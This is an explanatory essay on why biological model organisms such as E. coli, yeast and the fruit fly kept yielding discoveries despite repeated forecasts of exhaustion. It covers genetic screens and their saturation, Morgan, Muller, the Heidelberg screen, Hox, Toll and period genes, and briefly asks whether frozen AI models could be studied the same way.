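# Why biological model organisms kept yielding discoveries for a century, and whether frozen AI models could do the same

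## What a model organism is and what exhausting one would mean

A model organism is a species that a large community of biologists studies with shared strains, tools and databases, in the hope that the findings will hold for other species. Familiar examples are the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*), the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the mouse. Much of what biologists know about how cells copy their DNA, make proteins and divide comes from these species. Geneticists have bred flies and mice in laboratories for more than a century, and they took up yeast and *E. coli* in the 1930s and 1940s.

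Since the 1960s, some of the people who did most to build this research have predicted that it would soon run out of important things to find. How wrong they were depends on what exhausting a species would mean.

### Model organisms and other laboratory animals

Most animals used in experiments are not model organisms. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish the two by how far researchers expect a result to apply beyond the animal studied (its "representational scope") and how many kinds of phenomena they use the animal to study (its "representational target"). An ordinary experimental organism can be narrow in both respects. In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi studied the lungs of frogs, which are simpler than a mammal's but similar enough to stand in for them. Guinea pigs helped researchers discover vitamin C because, unlike pigeons, they develop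 something like scurvy on certain diets. Research on fruit flies, which are a model organism, is broader and covers heredity, development, physiology and evolution. Researchers want to combine the results into one account of the whole animal, and they often expect that account to bear on humans.

A model organism is also partly manufactured. *Model Organisms* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2020) describes how researchers breed or engineer a standard strain that varies as little as possible between generations, then call it "wild type" even though it is a product of the laboratory. They also build stock centres, conferences and databases around the strain. Small bodies, short lives and many offspring make all this easier. The guinea pig has long pregnancies and few young, and mice and rats had displaced it by the mid-twentieth century as genetics grew in importance.

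Ankeny and Leonelli found that the term "model organism" was not in common use even in the late 1980s. It spread with the Human Genome Project of the 1990s, and the US National Institutes of Health eventually listed thirteen species under it. *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* reports that research interest declines smoothly from the most popular species to the least, with no gap separating a special group. This is a good reason not to treat the thirteen as a natural class. It is a weaker objection to a definition based on how a community organises its work, since two species could attract similar numbers of papers while only one of them had a standard strain and a stock centre. The same paper also acknowledges that funders might eventually create a gap by putting their genome and database money into a short list of species.

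### Genes, mutants and genetic screens

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually specifies one protein. A mutant is an organism with a gene that differs from the usual version. A strain is a line of organisms that laboratories keep as genetically uniform as possible so that groups on different continents can compare results.

Researchers use genetic screens to find the genes behind a process. They make or collect many mutants and pick out those with a chosen defect. They usually make the mutants with a chemical or radiation that damages DNA at random. A typical dose causes 10 to 100 mutations in each set of chromosomes, according to *Counting Mutagenized Genomes and Optimizing Genetic Screens in Caenorhabditis elegans*, and a worm laboratory has to examine thousands of animals to find nearly all the relevant genes.

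Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, described an early hunt for mutants in a letter of 5 June 1963, which Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces. His group was collecting bacteria that grew normally at 37°C but not at all at 44°C. A laboratory can use such mutants to study defects that would otherwise kill the cell, because it can grow the bacteria at the lower temperature, then raise the temperature and see what fails. Some of Brenner's mutants built neither the membrane nor the wall that should separate two daughter cells, while others built the membrane but no wall. Brenner thought that with enough mutants like these, one could identify the steps of cell division.

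In forward genetics, biologists start from a defect and look for the gene that causes it. In reverse genetics, they start from a gene, often one they know only from its DNA sequence, disable it, and look for a defect. Forward genetics can find genes nobody suspected, because it needs no prior idea of which genes matter, but it finds only the defects somebody thought to look for. Reverse genetics can study a gene whose loss causes no obvious defect, if somebody already knows the gene exists.

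### Three meanings of return

Whether a species is still worth studying depends on the measure. *Discoveries per year* is the number a field makes annually, regardless of how many people work in it. *Discoveries per unit of effort* is the number it makes per researcher, per paper or per dollar. *Completion of a fixed list* is the share of a finite set of questions, such as what each gene in a species does, that the field has answered. "Diminishing returns" refers to a decline in discoveries per unit of effort, where each additional unit of research on the same object yields less than the one before.

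An invented example shows how the measures can move in different directions. Suppose 100 researchers make 50 discoveries a year about some bacterium, and 20 of those discoveries supply a function for a gene that had none. A generation later, 400 researchers make 100 discoveries a year, but most concern genes that were already well known, and only 5 supply a missing function. Discoveries per year have doubled, but discoveries per researcher have halved, and the list of genes with known functions is growing at a quarter of its former rate. A funder who looks only at the annual total and a critic who looks only at the list could therefore reach opposite conclusions from correct numbers.

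The example is realistic. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in 2007 more than 1,000 of them were still uncharacterized, even though there were more than 40,000 papers on yeast and more yeast researchers than yeast genes (Peña-Castillo and Hughes, 2007, *Why are there still over 1,000 uncharacterized yeast genes?*).

### An exhausted tool and an exhausted organism

Any one screen finds new genes more slowly as it continues, and Tokunaga, Kokubu and colleagues (2014) measured this slowdown in *Simulation and estimation of gene number in a biological pathway*. They used mouse stem cells that carry one copy of each chromosome instead of two, so that a single mutation is enough to disable a gene. They treated the cells with a mutagen and then with a bacterial toxin. The toxin kills cells by binding to proteins that a particular fatty anchor holds to the cell surface, so the survivors were cells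 that could no longer make the anchor. Biologists already knew 22 genes whose loss should allow a cell to survive. The first 22 mutations that the group identified fell in 11 of these genes. The count rose to 15 genes after 40 mutations, 18 after 71 and 20 after 115. The rate of discovery therefore fell from one new gene for every two mutations at the start to one for every 22 in the last stretch.

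One of the two genes that were never found is the shortest of the set, so random damage is less likely to hit it. Testing more mutants would probably have revealed it. More mutants would not have revealed three other genes in the same pathway. A cell that loses one of these can still make some anchors, so the toxin still kills it, and finding these genes would have required a different test.

The same reasoning extends to a whole field, in a much simplified form. The following model is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real species. Suppose a new tool brings *N* findings within reach, and each year researchers make a share *p* of the findings that remain. After *t* − 1 years, *N*(1 − *p*)^(*t* − 1) findings remain, so in year *t* the field makes

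*N* *p* (1 − *p*)^(*t* − 1)

of them. With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1, the field makes 100 findings in the first year, 90 in the second and about 14 in the twentieth. Now let a second tool arrive in year 21 and expose another 1,000.

| Year | Findings from the old tool | Findings from the new tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 10 | 39 | – | 39 |
| 20 | 14 | – | 14 |
| 21 | 12 | 100 | 112 |
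| 30 | 5 | 39 | 43 |
| 40 | 2 | 14 | 15 |

(The entries are rounded, so a row may not add up exactly.)

By year 20, the field's annual yield would have fallen by six-sevenths. An observer could not tell from the first twenty years of figures whether the organism was nearly used up or only the tool was, and could not use them to predict the yield in year 21. The model is mainly useful for showing that a falling yield is evidence that a tool is running out. To conclude that the organism is running out, one also has to know that no better tool is coming.

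Completion of a fixed list has a similar weakness. By the end of year 20, the field has made 878 of the 1,000 findings known to be possible, so researchers could fairly call it 88% finished. If they include the findings that the second tool exposes, the same work is only 44% of 2,000. Something like this happened in yeast genetics in 1992, when the first complete sequence of a yeast chromosome appeared. *Hidden in plain sight* recounts that previously undetected genes outnumbered the mapped ones by five to one, although most researchers had assumed they already knew most of the yeast's genes.

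Increasing effort can also hide a decline for a while. To keep making 100 findings a year with the first tool alone, the field would have to find half of what remained in year 9 and all of the rest in year 10. The annual count would stay at 100 through year 10 and then fall to zero.

In the model, all findings are equally important and equally easy to make, but in real screens the easy genes are found first and the harder ones keep turning up for longer than the model predicts. The model also leaves out the new questions that findings raise, which is the omission that matters most for biologists' forecasts.

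### Forecasts of an end

In a 1963 letter, Brenner told Max Perutz, the head of his laboratory, that nearly all the "classical" problems of molecular biology had been solved or would be within a decade, and that many more biochemists would arrive to work out the chemical details. He wanted to move on to embryonic development and the nervous system. The formal proposal to Britain's Medical Research Council that October was blunter, predicting no further discovery in the field as important as messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the machinery that makes proteins. Its appendix introduced the small worm that Brenner planned to study.

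Gunther Stent, who had worked on the viruses that infect *E. coli*, thought much the same. In *Waiting for the Paradox*, Stent (1966) wrote that by 1961 the workings of heredity in these viruses were more or less understood and only details remained. His standard was high. Physicists had come into biology after the war hoping that the gene would force them to discover new laws of physics, and it had not. Much of what biologists value would fail that test. Stent repeated the argument in a 1968 *Science* article, "That Was the Molecular Biology That Was", and broadened it in a book the next year. In *Switching from Prokaryotic Molecular Biology to Eukaryotic Molecular Biology*, Nomura (2009) summarizes Stent as concluding that science might have no major conceptual breakthroughs left to make, except perhaps about the human brain.

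People acted on these views. Nomura describes an exodus from *E. coli* while many important problems in it remained unsolved. Stent left for the leech, Seymour Benzer for the fruit fly, George Streisinger for the zebrafish and Brenner for the worm. Some of those moves were great successes, so the forecast was useful to those who believed it, whether or not it was right about *E. coli*.

Brenner partly took this back. In an interview that Web of Stories recorded in 1994, he still held that he and his colleagues had been right, "if arrogant", to leave the rest to others. But he said that routine work raises important problems that nobody can foresee. Biologists had thought at least ten times that DNA replication was solved, he said, and each time they realized they needed something more, such as a step that corrects copying errors. He expected people to be working on it for another twenty years.

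Francis Crick asked what it would take to finish studying an organism. His proposal, *Project K: "The Complete Solution of E. coli"*, circulated in 1967 and was published as Crick (1973). He would consider *E. coli* solved when nothing seemed to remain "which further experiment could not easily explain using well-established facts and ideas". This did not require a full inventory of the cell, and he doubted that anyone would ever determine the sequence and structure of every protein in it. Biologists could therefore meet his standard with many details still unknown. But they could never be sure they had met it, since replication had already seemed solved ten times.

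Much of Crick's paper is about waste. A laboratory that wanted mutants of one gene had to make mutants of many genes and throw most of them away. Another would grow a large culture, extract one molecule and discard everything else. Crick proposed a central laboratory that would classify, store and supply mutants of all possible genes. He wanted most workers to use the same strain of the same species, probably *E. coli* K12. He thought yeast was "probably too big" and that too many different yeasts were in use. By 1973 others had taken up parts of the scheme, including the supply of mutants, but Crick knew of nobody setting up the central laboratory, and no group had made complete knowledge of *E. coli* its declared aim.

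Yeast later attracted forecasts of its own. Mark Johnston, then president of the Genetics Society of America, joked at a meeting in Seattle that yeast research would end on 1 April 2007, give or take 8.37 days. Maher reports in *Yeast* that Johnston had noticed the number of "known" yeast genes rising in a straight line, which had reached 4,679 and would hit 6,000 on April Fool's Day. The forecast assumed the line would stay straight, but discoveries slow as a search nears saturation. Twelve days before the predicted date, the main yeast database still listed more than 1,000 genes as uncharacterized.

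Johnston made the case seriously in *Science* in 2005 with another yeast geneticist, Stanley Fields. They asked whether success had put model organisms in danger. Biologists had answered many of the crucial questions, at least in part, human disease research was drawing people and money away, and tools that once worked only in simple species now worked in mammals. They expected yeast to be "solved" within 20 to 30 years, between 2025 and 2035. Like Crick, they did not think this required every detail. The exact function of some gene products might stay unknown, but no basic molecular process would remain obscure. They still did not want to retire model organisms, which they thought biologists would go on using to develop methods and to explain the genes that human geneticists found. But they expected yeast to lose its privileged place eventually, and the others to follow. Davis (2004) had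 suggested in *The age of model organisms* that the importance of model organisms was arguably fading already, as biologists turned back to the variety of living things.

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where companies often replace a system within months, long before anyone understands how it works. A frozen model is a trained neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. Many laboratories could study the same one, as they do with a standard strain. If developers paused work on stronger systems, as some people urge, researchers might have years to study one frozen model, and it would matter whether they kept making discoveries or stopped finding anything new after applying the first few tools.

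## The fruit fly: chromosomes, mutations and the embryo

Biologists have used fruit flies to study a series of quite different questions, each of which became answerable with a new tool or a new way of looking. One search, for the genes that lay out the embryo, was so nearly complete that the researchers could estimate how few genes were left to find.

### White eyes and the first gene map

After botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on peas in 1900, breeders confirmed his ratios in many other species, but they did not know what his hereditary "factors" physically were. Walter Sutton had suggested that chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus, carried them, but the breeders did not see how strong his argument was, according to National Academies Press' *Heredity and Development*.

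Thomas Hunt Morgan, at Columbia University, wanted an animal that was cheaper than mice and would fit in a small laboratory (Giansanti, Frappaolo and Piergentili, *Drosophila melanogaster*, 2025). According to The Scientist's *Lords of the Fly, circa 1910*, his group exposed about 60 generations of flies to extreme temperatures, salts, acids, X-rays and radium without seeing a single mutant. Then, in early 1910, a male with white eyes appeared among the usual red-eyed flies.

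In *Sex Limited Inheritance in Drosophila*, Morgan (1910) reported breeding the white-eyed male to its red-eyed sisters. He got 1,237 red-eyed offspring and three white-eyed males, which he attributed to new mutations and ignored. When he bred the red-eyed offspring with one another, he got 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males and 782 white-eyed males, but no white-eyed females. He showed that females could also have white eyes by crossing the original male with some of its daughters, which produced 88 white-eyed females among 435 offspring.

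The pattern makes sense if the eye-colour gene lies on the X chromosome. A female has two X chromosomes, while a male has one, which he gets from his mother. The red version of the gene masks the white version, so a daughter needs two white versions to have white eyes and a son needs only one. Morgan tested several predictions of this kind. For example, a white-eyed female mated to a red-eyed male should have only red-eyed daughters and only white-eyed sons, and this is what happened. Morgan wrote of a factor for red eyes and a factor for sex that "have never existed apart". He did not mention chromosomes in the paper, but the result became a main piece of evidence that they carry genes.

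More mutants on the X chromosome followed, and their genes were not always inherited together. When a female makes eggs, her two X chromosomes line up and can swap matching stretches, which geneticists call crossing over. Morgan supposed that the farther apart two genes lay, the more often they would separate. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in his laboratory, realized that he could use how often genes separated to map their positions. He took 1% of crossing over as one unit of distance, as National Academies Press' *Alfred Henry Sturtevant* explains. According to History of Information's *Alfred Sturtevant Uses Cross-Over Data to Construct the First Genetic Map*, he took a stack of laboratory data home and spent most of a night drawing the map. He published it in 1913 in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila*.

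Suppose a mother has mutant versions of three genes, A, B and C, on one X chromosome and normal versions on the other. A laboratory examines 1,000 of her sons, because a son's only X chromosome comes from his mother. A and B have separated in 100 sons (10%), so each of these sons shows one of the two mutations without the other. B and C have separated in 200 sons (20%), and A and C in 260 (26%). A and C separate most often, so B must lie between them.

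The two shorter distances add up to 30, not 26, because some chromosomes cross over twice, once on each side of B. The second crossover puts A and C back together, and the son looks as if nothing had happened between them. If the two crossovers are independent, this should happen in 10% × 20% = 2% of sons. Each of these sons counts once towards the A–B figure and once towards the B–C figure but not at all towards A–C, which gives 10 + 20 − (2 × 2) = 26. Geneticists therefore build long distances out of short ones and put A and C 30 units apart. (In real flies one crossover tends to prevent another nearby, so the correction is smaller.)

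With enough mutants, a geneticist could now map any gene that had a visible effect. But mutants appeared only by chance, and nothing Morgan tried had made them more common.

### Muller's X-rays

Hermann Muller, who had begun working with Morgan in 1910, finally produced mutations at will with X-rays, in experiments he started at the end of 1926 and published in 1927. Morgan's group had already tried X-rays, but Muller had a much better way of detecting their effects.

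Muller used an X chromosome named ClB, which dates from 1919. It has a rearrangement that suppresses crossing over, a mutation that kills any male who inherits it, and a marker that gives females narrow eyes. He irradiated males and mated them to females with a ClB chromosome. Their narrow-eyed daughters had one ClB chromosome and one irradiated X from their father, and Muller bred each of them separately. Half of each daughter's sons inherited ClB and died. The other half inherited the irradiated X, and they died too if the X-rays had caused a new lethal mutation on it. Muller could therefore detect a new lethal mutation by looking for a bottle without males, instead of searching thousands of flies for an odd wing or eye.

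Lethal mutations are also much more common than visible ones, so he had more to find. Giansanti and colleagues write that he could show a quantitative connection between the radiation and the number of lethal mutations.

X-rays and, later, chemicals ended the shortage of mutants. Geneticists also built "balancer" chromosomes, which work on similar principles to ClB and keep a lethal mutation in a living stock for generations. They used the giant banded chromosomes in the salivary glands of fly larvae to match genes to physical places. By the 1940s they could make, keep and map mutants, but they still could not tell what a gene was made of or how it acted, and more mutants of the same sort would not have helped much.

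### The quieter decades

Microbes suited those questions better. George Beadle, for example, studied the eye colours of flies with Boris Ephrussi in the 1930s, but by 1941 he and Edward Tatum were using mutants of a bread mould to work out the steps of its chemistry. Once biologists realised that genes are made of DNA, many concentrated on bacteria and bacterial viruses, which were simple enough for them to work out the molecular details (Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2022, *Developmental genetics with model organisms*).

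Embryos seemed too hard to study in 1965, when James Watson questioned in his textbook whether biologists had "sufficient background at this time to attack embryology at a molecular level", according to Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard (2016) in *The Heidelberg Screen for Pattern Mutants of Drosophila*. They add that until the mid-1970s, most of the fly genes under study affected the adult's eyes, bristles, wings or colouring. The fly's eggs are opaque, and few people looked inside them.

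Some researchers still studied the fly. Donald Poulson's group at Yale described the embryo in detail, Edward Lewis, in California, collected mutants in which one part of the body turned into another, and Seymour Benzer studied the fly's behaviour. But Nüsslein-Volhard (1995), in *The Identification of Genes Controlling Development in Flies and Fishes*, describes the mutants that affect development as having accumulated "more or less fortuitously" since 1922. These accounts trace where the excitement went but do not count researchers or papers, so it is hard to say how much fly genetics shrank. It is unlikely that there was nothing left to find in the fly, since the genes that made it famous again were there the whole time.

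### The Heidelberg screen

Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus shared a laboratory at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg from 1978 to 1981. They wanted to know how many genes it takes to lay out an embryo and what goes wrong when each one fails. Biochemistry offered no obvious way to find out. Wieschaus (1995) recalled in his Nobel lecture that estimates of the number of different RNA molecules in an embryo ran from 10,000 to 50,000, and nobody knew how to pick out the ones that mattered. The genetic methods of the previous sixty years seemed more promising.

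They looked at a different part of the life cycle. The larva develops within a day, and its skin secretes a cuticle with a belt of small hooks on the underside of each segment. An observer can see at once if a segment is missing or back to front. The cuticle also stays intact for some time after an embryo dies, so they could study mutations that killed the embryo.

Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard fed male flies a chemical mutagen, at a dose that mutated any particular gene in about one sperm in 1,000. They bred a separate family from each fly that inherited a treated chromosome. After two generations of inbreeding, brothers and sisters with one copy of the same mutation mated with each other, and a quarter of their embryos had two copies. The flies lived in blocks of tubes glued together and laid their eggs on plates of apple-juice agar, so a single plate held eggs from many families in known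 positions. After 24 hours the normal larvae had hatched, leaving the dead mutants. They made these embryos transparent and examined them together at a microscope built for two observers, which reduced the risk of missing something through tiredness. They threw out embryos that looked normal or just poorly formed, and kept any with a specific defect.

They ran separate screens for the three large chromosomes. Altogether they bred 26,978 families with an estimated 17,200 lethal mutations, and kept almost 600 mutants. They crossed similar mutants to find out whether the same gene was defective in both. If embryos with one copy of each mutation still showed the defect, neither parent had supplied a working copy of the gene, so both mutations were in the same gene. The mutants they kept had defects in 120 different genes.

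Many colleagues had expected thousands of genes to affect the larva's pattern, which would have been too many to manage. Going by the usual estimate of about 5,000 genes that a fly cannot live without, only about one in forty affected the pattern when mutated.

### How they knew the screen was nearly finished

They had planned for an average of about five mutations per gene. If mutations occur at random and average *m* per gene, the chance of missing a given gene is e^(−*m*). With *m* = 5 this is 0.7%, or roughly one gene in 150.

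The results for the second chromosome were close to the plan. Nüsslein-Volhard, Wieschaus and Kluding (1984), in *Mutations affecting the pattern of the larval cuticle in Drosophila melanogaster*, reported 272 mutants in 61 genes. Of these genes, 48 had more than one mutant, with an average of 5.4 each, and 13 had only one. A standard statistical rule estimates the chance that the next find will be new as the share of finds that have turned up only once. Here that share is 13 out of 272, so finding one more gene would have taken another 21 mutants on average. The mouse-cell screen of Tokunaga and colleagues had slowed to almost exactly that rate when it ended.

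This reasoning has a weak point, because some genes are easier to mutate than others. *Molecular Genetic Analyses of Polytene Chromosome Region 72A-D* describes a later search of one small region of a fly chromosome that found 188 mutations in 22 genes. The average was 8.5 per gene, but one gene had 37 and another had only one. If every gene had been equally easy to mutate, a gene with a single mutation would have been very unlikely. A search can therefore average many mutations per gene and still miss some genes entirely.

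The best evidence came from a second screen of the X chromosome, as large as the original, which turned up only one additional gene, *brinker*.

So the screen was close to saturated only for genes whose individual loss visibly changes the larva's cuticle. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard had foreseen that it would miss several kinds of gene. Some genes have a duplicate that makes up for their loss. For others, the mother puts the gene's products into the egg, so an embryo can develop a long way without a working copy of its own. Defects confined to the internal organs might not show on the outside.

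Later screens targeted these gaps. Searches in Tübingen and Princeton found about 30 maternal genes that set up the axes of the egg. One was *bicoid*, whose protein is concentrated at the front end, thins out towards the back, and switches on different genes at different concentrations. The zoologist Theodor Boveri had suggested in 1901 that a graded substance might organise the egg in this way. In the early 1990s Corey Goodman's laboratory used stains for the nervous system to examine 13,000 lines and found several more genes, including *robo*. Other screens, which removed whole stretches of chromosome, identified another eight to ten genes that affect the earliest changes in the embryo's shape.

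Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard note that the nervous-system and deletion screens each yielded fewer new genes than theirs had. Their screen for genes that pattern the embryo had saturated, and further effort on that question was yielding less even with improved methods. But researchers could still find new genes quickly by screening for a different trait. In 2011 *A Systematic Screen for Tube Morphogenesis and Branching Genes* reported a search for genes that shape the fly's breathing tubes. The search assigned 72 mutations to 28 genes, an average of only 2.6 each, and apparently had no hits in two genes already known to matter, so it was well short of saturation.

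In a memoir, Nüsslein-Volhard (2012) dates the start of her interest in the zebrafish to 1983, just after her group had finished a saturation screen for maternal genes on one fly chromosome.

### From named mutants to known molecules

In 1980 a gene like *Krüppel* was known only by a name, a map position and a picture of a deformed larva. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus did not know what proteins the genes encoded, but they could still work out a good deal from the pictures. The Node, a site for developmental biologists, describes the fifteen segmentation genes they first reported as falling into three classes. Mutants in "gap" genes lack a block of neighbouring segments, "pair-rule" mutants have the same defect in every other segment, and "segment-polarity" mutants have it in every segment. These patterns suggested that the embryo divides itself into broad regions, then into stripes, then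 into single segments.

To test the idea, biologists needed to isolate the genes. The usual method in the early 1980s was a chromosome walk. A researcher started from a piece of DNA known to lie near the gene, used its end to find an overlapping piece, and repeated this until reaching the gene. The bands on the giant chromosomes showed roughly where to start. One group cloned *Krüppel* from DNA it had cut directly out of a single band.

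The other new tool was the P element, a short stretch of DNA that can insert itself into a fly's chromosomes. In 1982 Gerald Rubin and Allan Spradling used it to carry genes into flies. Researchers could then test directly whether they had cloned the right gene, since a normal copy should cure the mutant. P elements also cause mutations when they land inside a gene. Because their sequence is known, researchers can use them to locate the mutated gene and isolate the surrounding DNA, instead of walking along the chromosome to reach it.

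Once researchers had cloned the genes, they could stain embryos to see where each was active. Gap genes were active in broad regions, pair-rule genes in seven stripes and segment-polarity genes in fourteen or more. This matched the order that Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus had inferred from dead larvae.

Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard had given their mutants to other laboratories before publishing, and those laboratories identified many of the genes. Their counts allow a rough comparison of two of the senses of return:

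| By | Genes identified, of 120 | Share of the list | Average added per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 75 | 63% | about 7 (from 1984) |
| 2002 | 95 | 79% | about 3 |
| 2016 | 115 | 96% | about 1.4 |

Discovery of genes on the fixed list clearly slowed, and even the publication of the fly's full genome sequence in 2000 did not reverse this. But knowing the molecules raised questions that were not on the list. Many of the genes turned out to belong to a handful of signalling systems that cells use to communicate, such as Hedgehog, Wnt and Notch. Humans have the same systems, and faults in them cause birth defects and cancers. The cancer drug vismodegib works by blocking the human Hedgehog system.

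### Hox genes

The clearest surprise came from much older mutants. In *Antennapedia* flies, legs grow where the antennae should be. In *bithorax* flies, the small balancing organs behind the wings turn into a second pair of wings. Several groups cloned these genes by chromosome walking in 1983. By 1984, researchers had found that the genes share a short sequence, the homeobox, which encodes the part of the protein that attaches to DNA.

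They then found the same sequence in vertebrates. By 1989 biologists had shown that mice have clusters of related genes, now called Hox genes, arranged along the chromosome in the same order as the fly's and active in that order from head to tail. Flies and mice inherited the system from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago.

Hardly anyone had expected this. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard write that, as "faithful Darwinians", they find their own surprise hard to understand in retrospect. They suggest that embryologists had focused for so long on the differences between animals that comparing a frog with a fly seemed far-fetched. Because of the discovery, the most successful way to find important regulatory genes in the mouse was, for a time, to look for relatives of fly genes.

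Some findings from the fly did not apply to vertebrates. The fly embryo begins as one large cell with many nuclei, so proteins such as Bicoid can spread between them, and early vertebrate embryos have no such stage. Vertebrates also divide their bodies into segments by a different process, a kind of clock, and in zebrafish only one relative of the fly's segmentation genes takes part in it. The *bicoid* gene itself may exist only in flies and their close relatives. The signalling systems and the Hox genes are shared very widely, but researchers could not have assumed that animals use them in the same way.

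### Toll

The *Toll* gene illustrates the difference. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus found a *Toll* mutant by accident while screening a chromosome that does not carry the gene. In a normal egg, a signal on the future belly side activates the Toll protein, which causes another protein, Dorsal, to enter the nearby nuclei and switch on the genes for belly structures. By 1985 researchers knew *Toll* as a gene that helps determine which side of an embryo becomes the back and which becomes the belly.

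One hint that Toll might do something else was that Dorsal resembles NF-κB, a protein that switches on immune genes in mammalian cells. In 1996 Jules Hoffmann's group in Strasbourg reported that adult flies with a defective Toll pathway died of fungal infections that normal flies resisted. The following year, Ruslan Medzhitov and Charles Janeway at Yale described a human relative of Toll that could also switch on immune genes.

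Meanwhile, Bruce Beutler, in Texas, was trying to explain an old puzzle about a mouse strain called C3H/HeJ. These mice survive doses of lipopolysaccharide, a component of the outer coat of many bacteria, that cause fatal shock in ordinary mice, but they are unusually vulnerable to some of the live bacteria. Beutler's group traced the defect by breeding and mapping, and in 1998 reported that it was in *Tlr4*, one of the mouse relatives of *Toll*. The mice could not sense the bacterial molecule, so it did not send them into shock, but it also did not trigger the immune response they needed to fight infection.

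The fly results gave reason to believe that a receptor of this family detects infection. They did not lead Beutler to that stretch of mouse chromosome, and he would probably have reached the gene without them. The mechanisms also differ in an important way, as mouse Tlr4 responds to the bacterial molecule, whereas fly Toll responds to one of the fly's own proteins after other molecules have detected the microbe. Hoffmann and Beutler shared half of the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work.

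A list of fly genes with known functions would have shown *Toll* as already understood more than ten years before anyone connected it with immunity.

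## The fruit fly: behaviour and the wiring of the brain

While most fly geneticists were studying eyes, wings and bristles, Seymour Benzer wanted to study behaviour. He had earlier mapped the inside of a gene in a virus that infects bacteria. In the 1960s he thought a similar approach would work for behaviour: change one gene at a time, pick out the flies that behave oddly, and work back to the cause. Many biologists doubted it. Jerry Hirsch, who also studied the genetics of behaviour, thought behaviours were too complex to reduce to one gene or a few.

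In a 1968 article for Caltech's magazine, Benzer described mutation as a "microsurgical tool" for nervous systems too fine to dissect by hand. He acknowledged that the fly's brain was rather big for the purpose. He estimated that it had around a million neurons (nerve cells). He also acknowledged that the fly's body was too small for many of the usual electrical recordings. But he could breed flies in large numbers, and geneticists already knew more about them than about almost any other animal.

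### Sorting flies by what they do

Flies normally walk towards light. To find mutants that do not, Benzer built a device based on a chemist's method for separating molecules, as Brembs Lab's *The Benzer counter current apparatus* explains. The experimenter knocks a crowd of flies to the bottom of a tube and gives them a few seconds to walk towards a lamp, into a second tube. Only the flies that make the trip move one place along a row of tubes. After several rounds, a fly's place in the row shows how many times it walked to the light.

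Repeating the test makes rare mutants much easier to find. Suppose a normal fly walks to the light 90% of the time and a blind one, wandering at random, reaches it 30% of the time. Starting with 100,000 normal flies and 10 blind ones, one round would leave about 10,000 normal flies and 7 blind ones behind. After five independent rounds, about one normal fly and two blind ones would never have reached the light.

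Benzer also ran the test in the other direction, with the flies walking away from the light. As he described in 1973, this separated sluggish flies, which hardly moved either way, from "runners", which moved vigorously both ways, and from flies that walked normally but had no preference and were probably blind. His colleague Yoshiki Hotta then recorded electrical signals from the eyes. In some mutants the eye responded normally, so the fault had to be deeper in the nervous system.

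To find out which part of the body caused a mutant's abnormal behaviour, Hotta and Benzer bred mosaic flies, in which some tissues are mutant and others normal. One method uses an unstable, ring-shaped X chromosome that some cells lose early in development. Those cells keep only the other X, so any mutations on it show. By comparing hundreds of mosaics, Hotta and Benzer could estimate where in the embryo the relevant tissue came from. They found, for example, that flies that held their wings straight up had defective muscles.

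The cells that lose an X also become male, so a mosaic is part male and part female. Hotta and Benzer used this in 1976 to study courtship without any behavioural mutant. Mosaics vibrated a wing at females, as courting males do, if a certain part of the brain was male. They attempted copulation only if they had male tissue in the thoracic ganglion, a nerve centre in the middle of the body. The method could not locate the tissue much more precisely than this, because the researchers inferred the sex of hidden tissue from markers on the fly's surface.

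### Three mutants of one clock

Many organisms keep to a cycle of roughly 24 hours even in constant darkness. Konopka (1972), in *Circadian Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster*, reviewed attempts to use chemicals to find the mechanism of this internal clock. Most of the inhibitors and hormones tried had little effect on the clock. Heavy water and drugs that block protein synthesis did alter it, but biologists had learned little from this about how the clock worked.

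Ronald Konopka, a student of Benzer's, looked for mutants instead. He treated males with a mutagen and bred a separate stock from each of about 2,000 sons, keeping each stock in its own bottle. All the males in a stock had the same treated X chromosome, while the females had untreated ones and served as a comparison. Adult flies emerge from their pupal cases mostly around dawn, so he looked for bottles in which the females emerged mainly by day but the males emerged about equally by day and night.

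Konopka found three mutant strains. In constant darkness, flies of one strain emerged on a 19-hour cycle, flies of another on a 28-hour cycle, and flies of the third at no particular time. The third strain might have lacked a working clock, or each fly might have had a working clock but been out of step with the others. To find out which, he tracked single flies with infrared light, which does not disturb the clock. Individual flies of the third strain were also active at random times, while those of the other two kept to cycles of about 19 and 28 hours.

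All three mutations were near the same end of the X chromosome. Konopka crossed the strains to see whether one mutant could supply what another lacked, a test later used to group the Heidelberg mutants by gene. Females with the no-rhythm mutation on one X had a 19.5-hour cycle if the other X carried the short-cycle mutation, and a 30.6-hour cycle if it carried the long-cycle mutation. Neither combination restored a normal cycle, so the mutations were apparently all in one gene, which biologists later named *period*.

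Konopka and Benzer published this in 1971. They correctly suggested that the no-rhythm flies lacked the gene's product and that the other two strains made altered versions of it. They were struck that all three mutations were in one gene, because they expected many genes to contribute. Many do, but Konopka and Benzer had searched only the X chromosome and had only three mutants. Later screens in flies found *timeless*, *doubletime*, *cycle* and several more.

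### From the mutants to the mechanism

Konopka ended his thesis with a plan to find what the gene makes by separating the proteins and RNA of normal and mutant flies and looking for a difference. He did not mention isolating the gene itself, which nobody could yet do in flies. In 1984, 13 years after the paper on the mutants, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash at Brandeis University and Michael Young's group at Rockefeller University cloned *period*. Researchers used P elements to put a normal copy of the gene into arrhythmic flies, which restored their rhythm.

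The sequence of the *period* gene did not explain how the clock worked. *Discoveries of Molecular Mechanisms Controlling the Circadian Rhythm* (Nobel Assembly, 2017) describes two early proposals, both wrong. One was that PER, the protein the gene encodes, pumped something across a membrane until the build-up triggered a release. The other was that PER drew cells together so that they could form connections.

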